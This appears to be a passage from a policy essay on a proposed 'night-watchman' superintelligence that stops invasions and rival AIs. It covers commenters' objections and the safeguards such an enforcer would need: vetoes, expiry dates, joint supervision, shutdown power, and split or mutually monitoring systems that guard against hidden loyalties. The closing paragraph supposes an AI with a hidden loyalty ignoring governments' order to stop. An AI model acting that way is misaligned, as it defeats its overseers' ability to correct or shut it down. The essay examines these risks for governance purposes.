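*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a forum post, combines several of these limits in one proposal for an artificial superintelligence (ASI). The name comes from the "night-watchman state", an idea popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which the government does little more than protect people from violence and theft. The ASI would play a similar role between countries, stopping invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and any rival superintelligence that might threaten the peace, and leaving most other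 matters to people.

If Russia prepared to invade Poland, for instance, the AI would warn Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the AI would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. The AI would keep improving itself so that it could safely let others build stronger AIs too. The major powers would agree on its rules in advance and check that nobody had built in a back door. They could later change its duties or retire it, but only by consensus.

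The proposal assumes that the AI's builders have solved alignment. It also gives the AI the ambitious extra duties of blocking AI-enforced authoritarianism, underhanded negotiating tactics and early claims to other parts of space. A commenter objected that most negotiation uses leverage that somebody could call underhanded, and that major powers would not give up invasion as a last resort. The post itself suggests that China might insist on an exception for Taiwan, and with exceptions like that the AI would keep the peace only where the strongest states wanted it to.

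Another commenter pointed out that the possibility of war affects what countries will accept in negotiations today. If the AI ruled out war, something else would have to determine what happens when talks fail. Existing property rights might be a reasonable fallback on Earth, but nobody owns the resources in space. So even an AI that only kept the peace would influence how resources were divided.

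Requiring consensus for changes protects every major power, but it could also preserve a bad rule indefinitely. The post warns against naming the United States and China in the amendment rules, since neither may matter much in a century. But without named states, someone would have to decide which states counted as major powers, and if the AI decided, it would be choosing which states could retire it.

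A narrower version that stopped only catastrophic AI would avoid many of these disputes. One commenter suggested using AI investigators whose memories could be wiped, so that only an official report on the banned subject survived. Human inspectors, by contrast, would remember any trade secrets or private messages they saw. Another commenter replied that people have good reason to distrust a promise to search for only one thing, because later officials will be tempted to use the searches for other purposes.

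The post also considers dividing the AI into three systems, one to choose actions, another to check that they are within its mandate and a third to carry them out. If each independently had a 10 percent chance of a hidden loyalty, the chance that all three were disloyal would be one in a thousand. But if one company trained all three in the same way, they might well share the same flaw. An American and a Chinese system that watched each other would be more independent, but someone would have to decide what happened when they disagreed.

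### Which test cases can carry the safeguards

Destroying AI hardware by force allows very few safeguards against the attacker abusing its power. The attacker acts without other states' consent, so none of them has a veto or a vote, and its promises to stop at AI chips or to leave after ten years depend on its own restraint. Other states can still resist with their armies, but that means war. The most useful safeguard would be for the attacker to give up its own AI chips too. It would then still need soldiers and officials, who could refuse its orders. An attacker that kept its chips would have AI that nobody else could run, which is one of the conditions that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear most.

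The monitored cap can include most of these safeguards, because its members remain separate states with their own armies. The draft already has vetoes and a fairly narrow mandate. Its founders could add votes for other countries, review the shares on a schedule, and make the governing rules expire every ten years while keeping the training limits in force. The coalition would find it harder to give outsiders assurances, because it reserves the right to attack their data centres.

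The worst abuses of the cap might happen within member countries. Each government would gain new power over its own researchers, and a foreign veto wouldn't protect them if the other governments didn't care. The researchers would have to depend on national courts and a free press, which some members lack. A ruler could also use existing AI models for policing, since the cap restricts training far more than use.

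Safeguards such as vetoes and expiry dates can limit an AI enforcer only if its makers build them in before it becomes too powerful for anyone to stop. Several governments could jointly supervise its training, publish its rules and each hold the power to shut it down. A company or state that launched the AI alone would have little reason to accept such terms. Even under joint control, the safeguards would work only if the AI obeyed them. If it had a hidden loyalty, the governments might discover this only when it ignored their order to stop.
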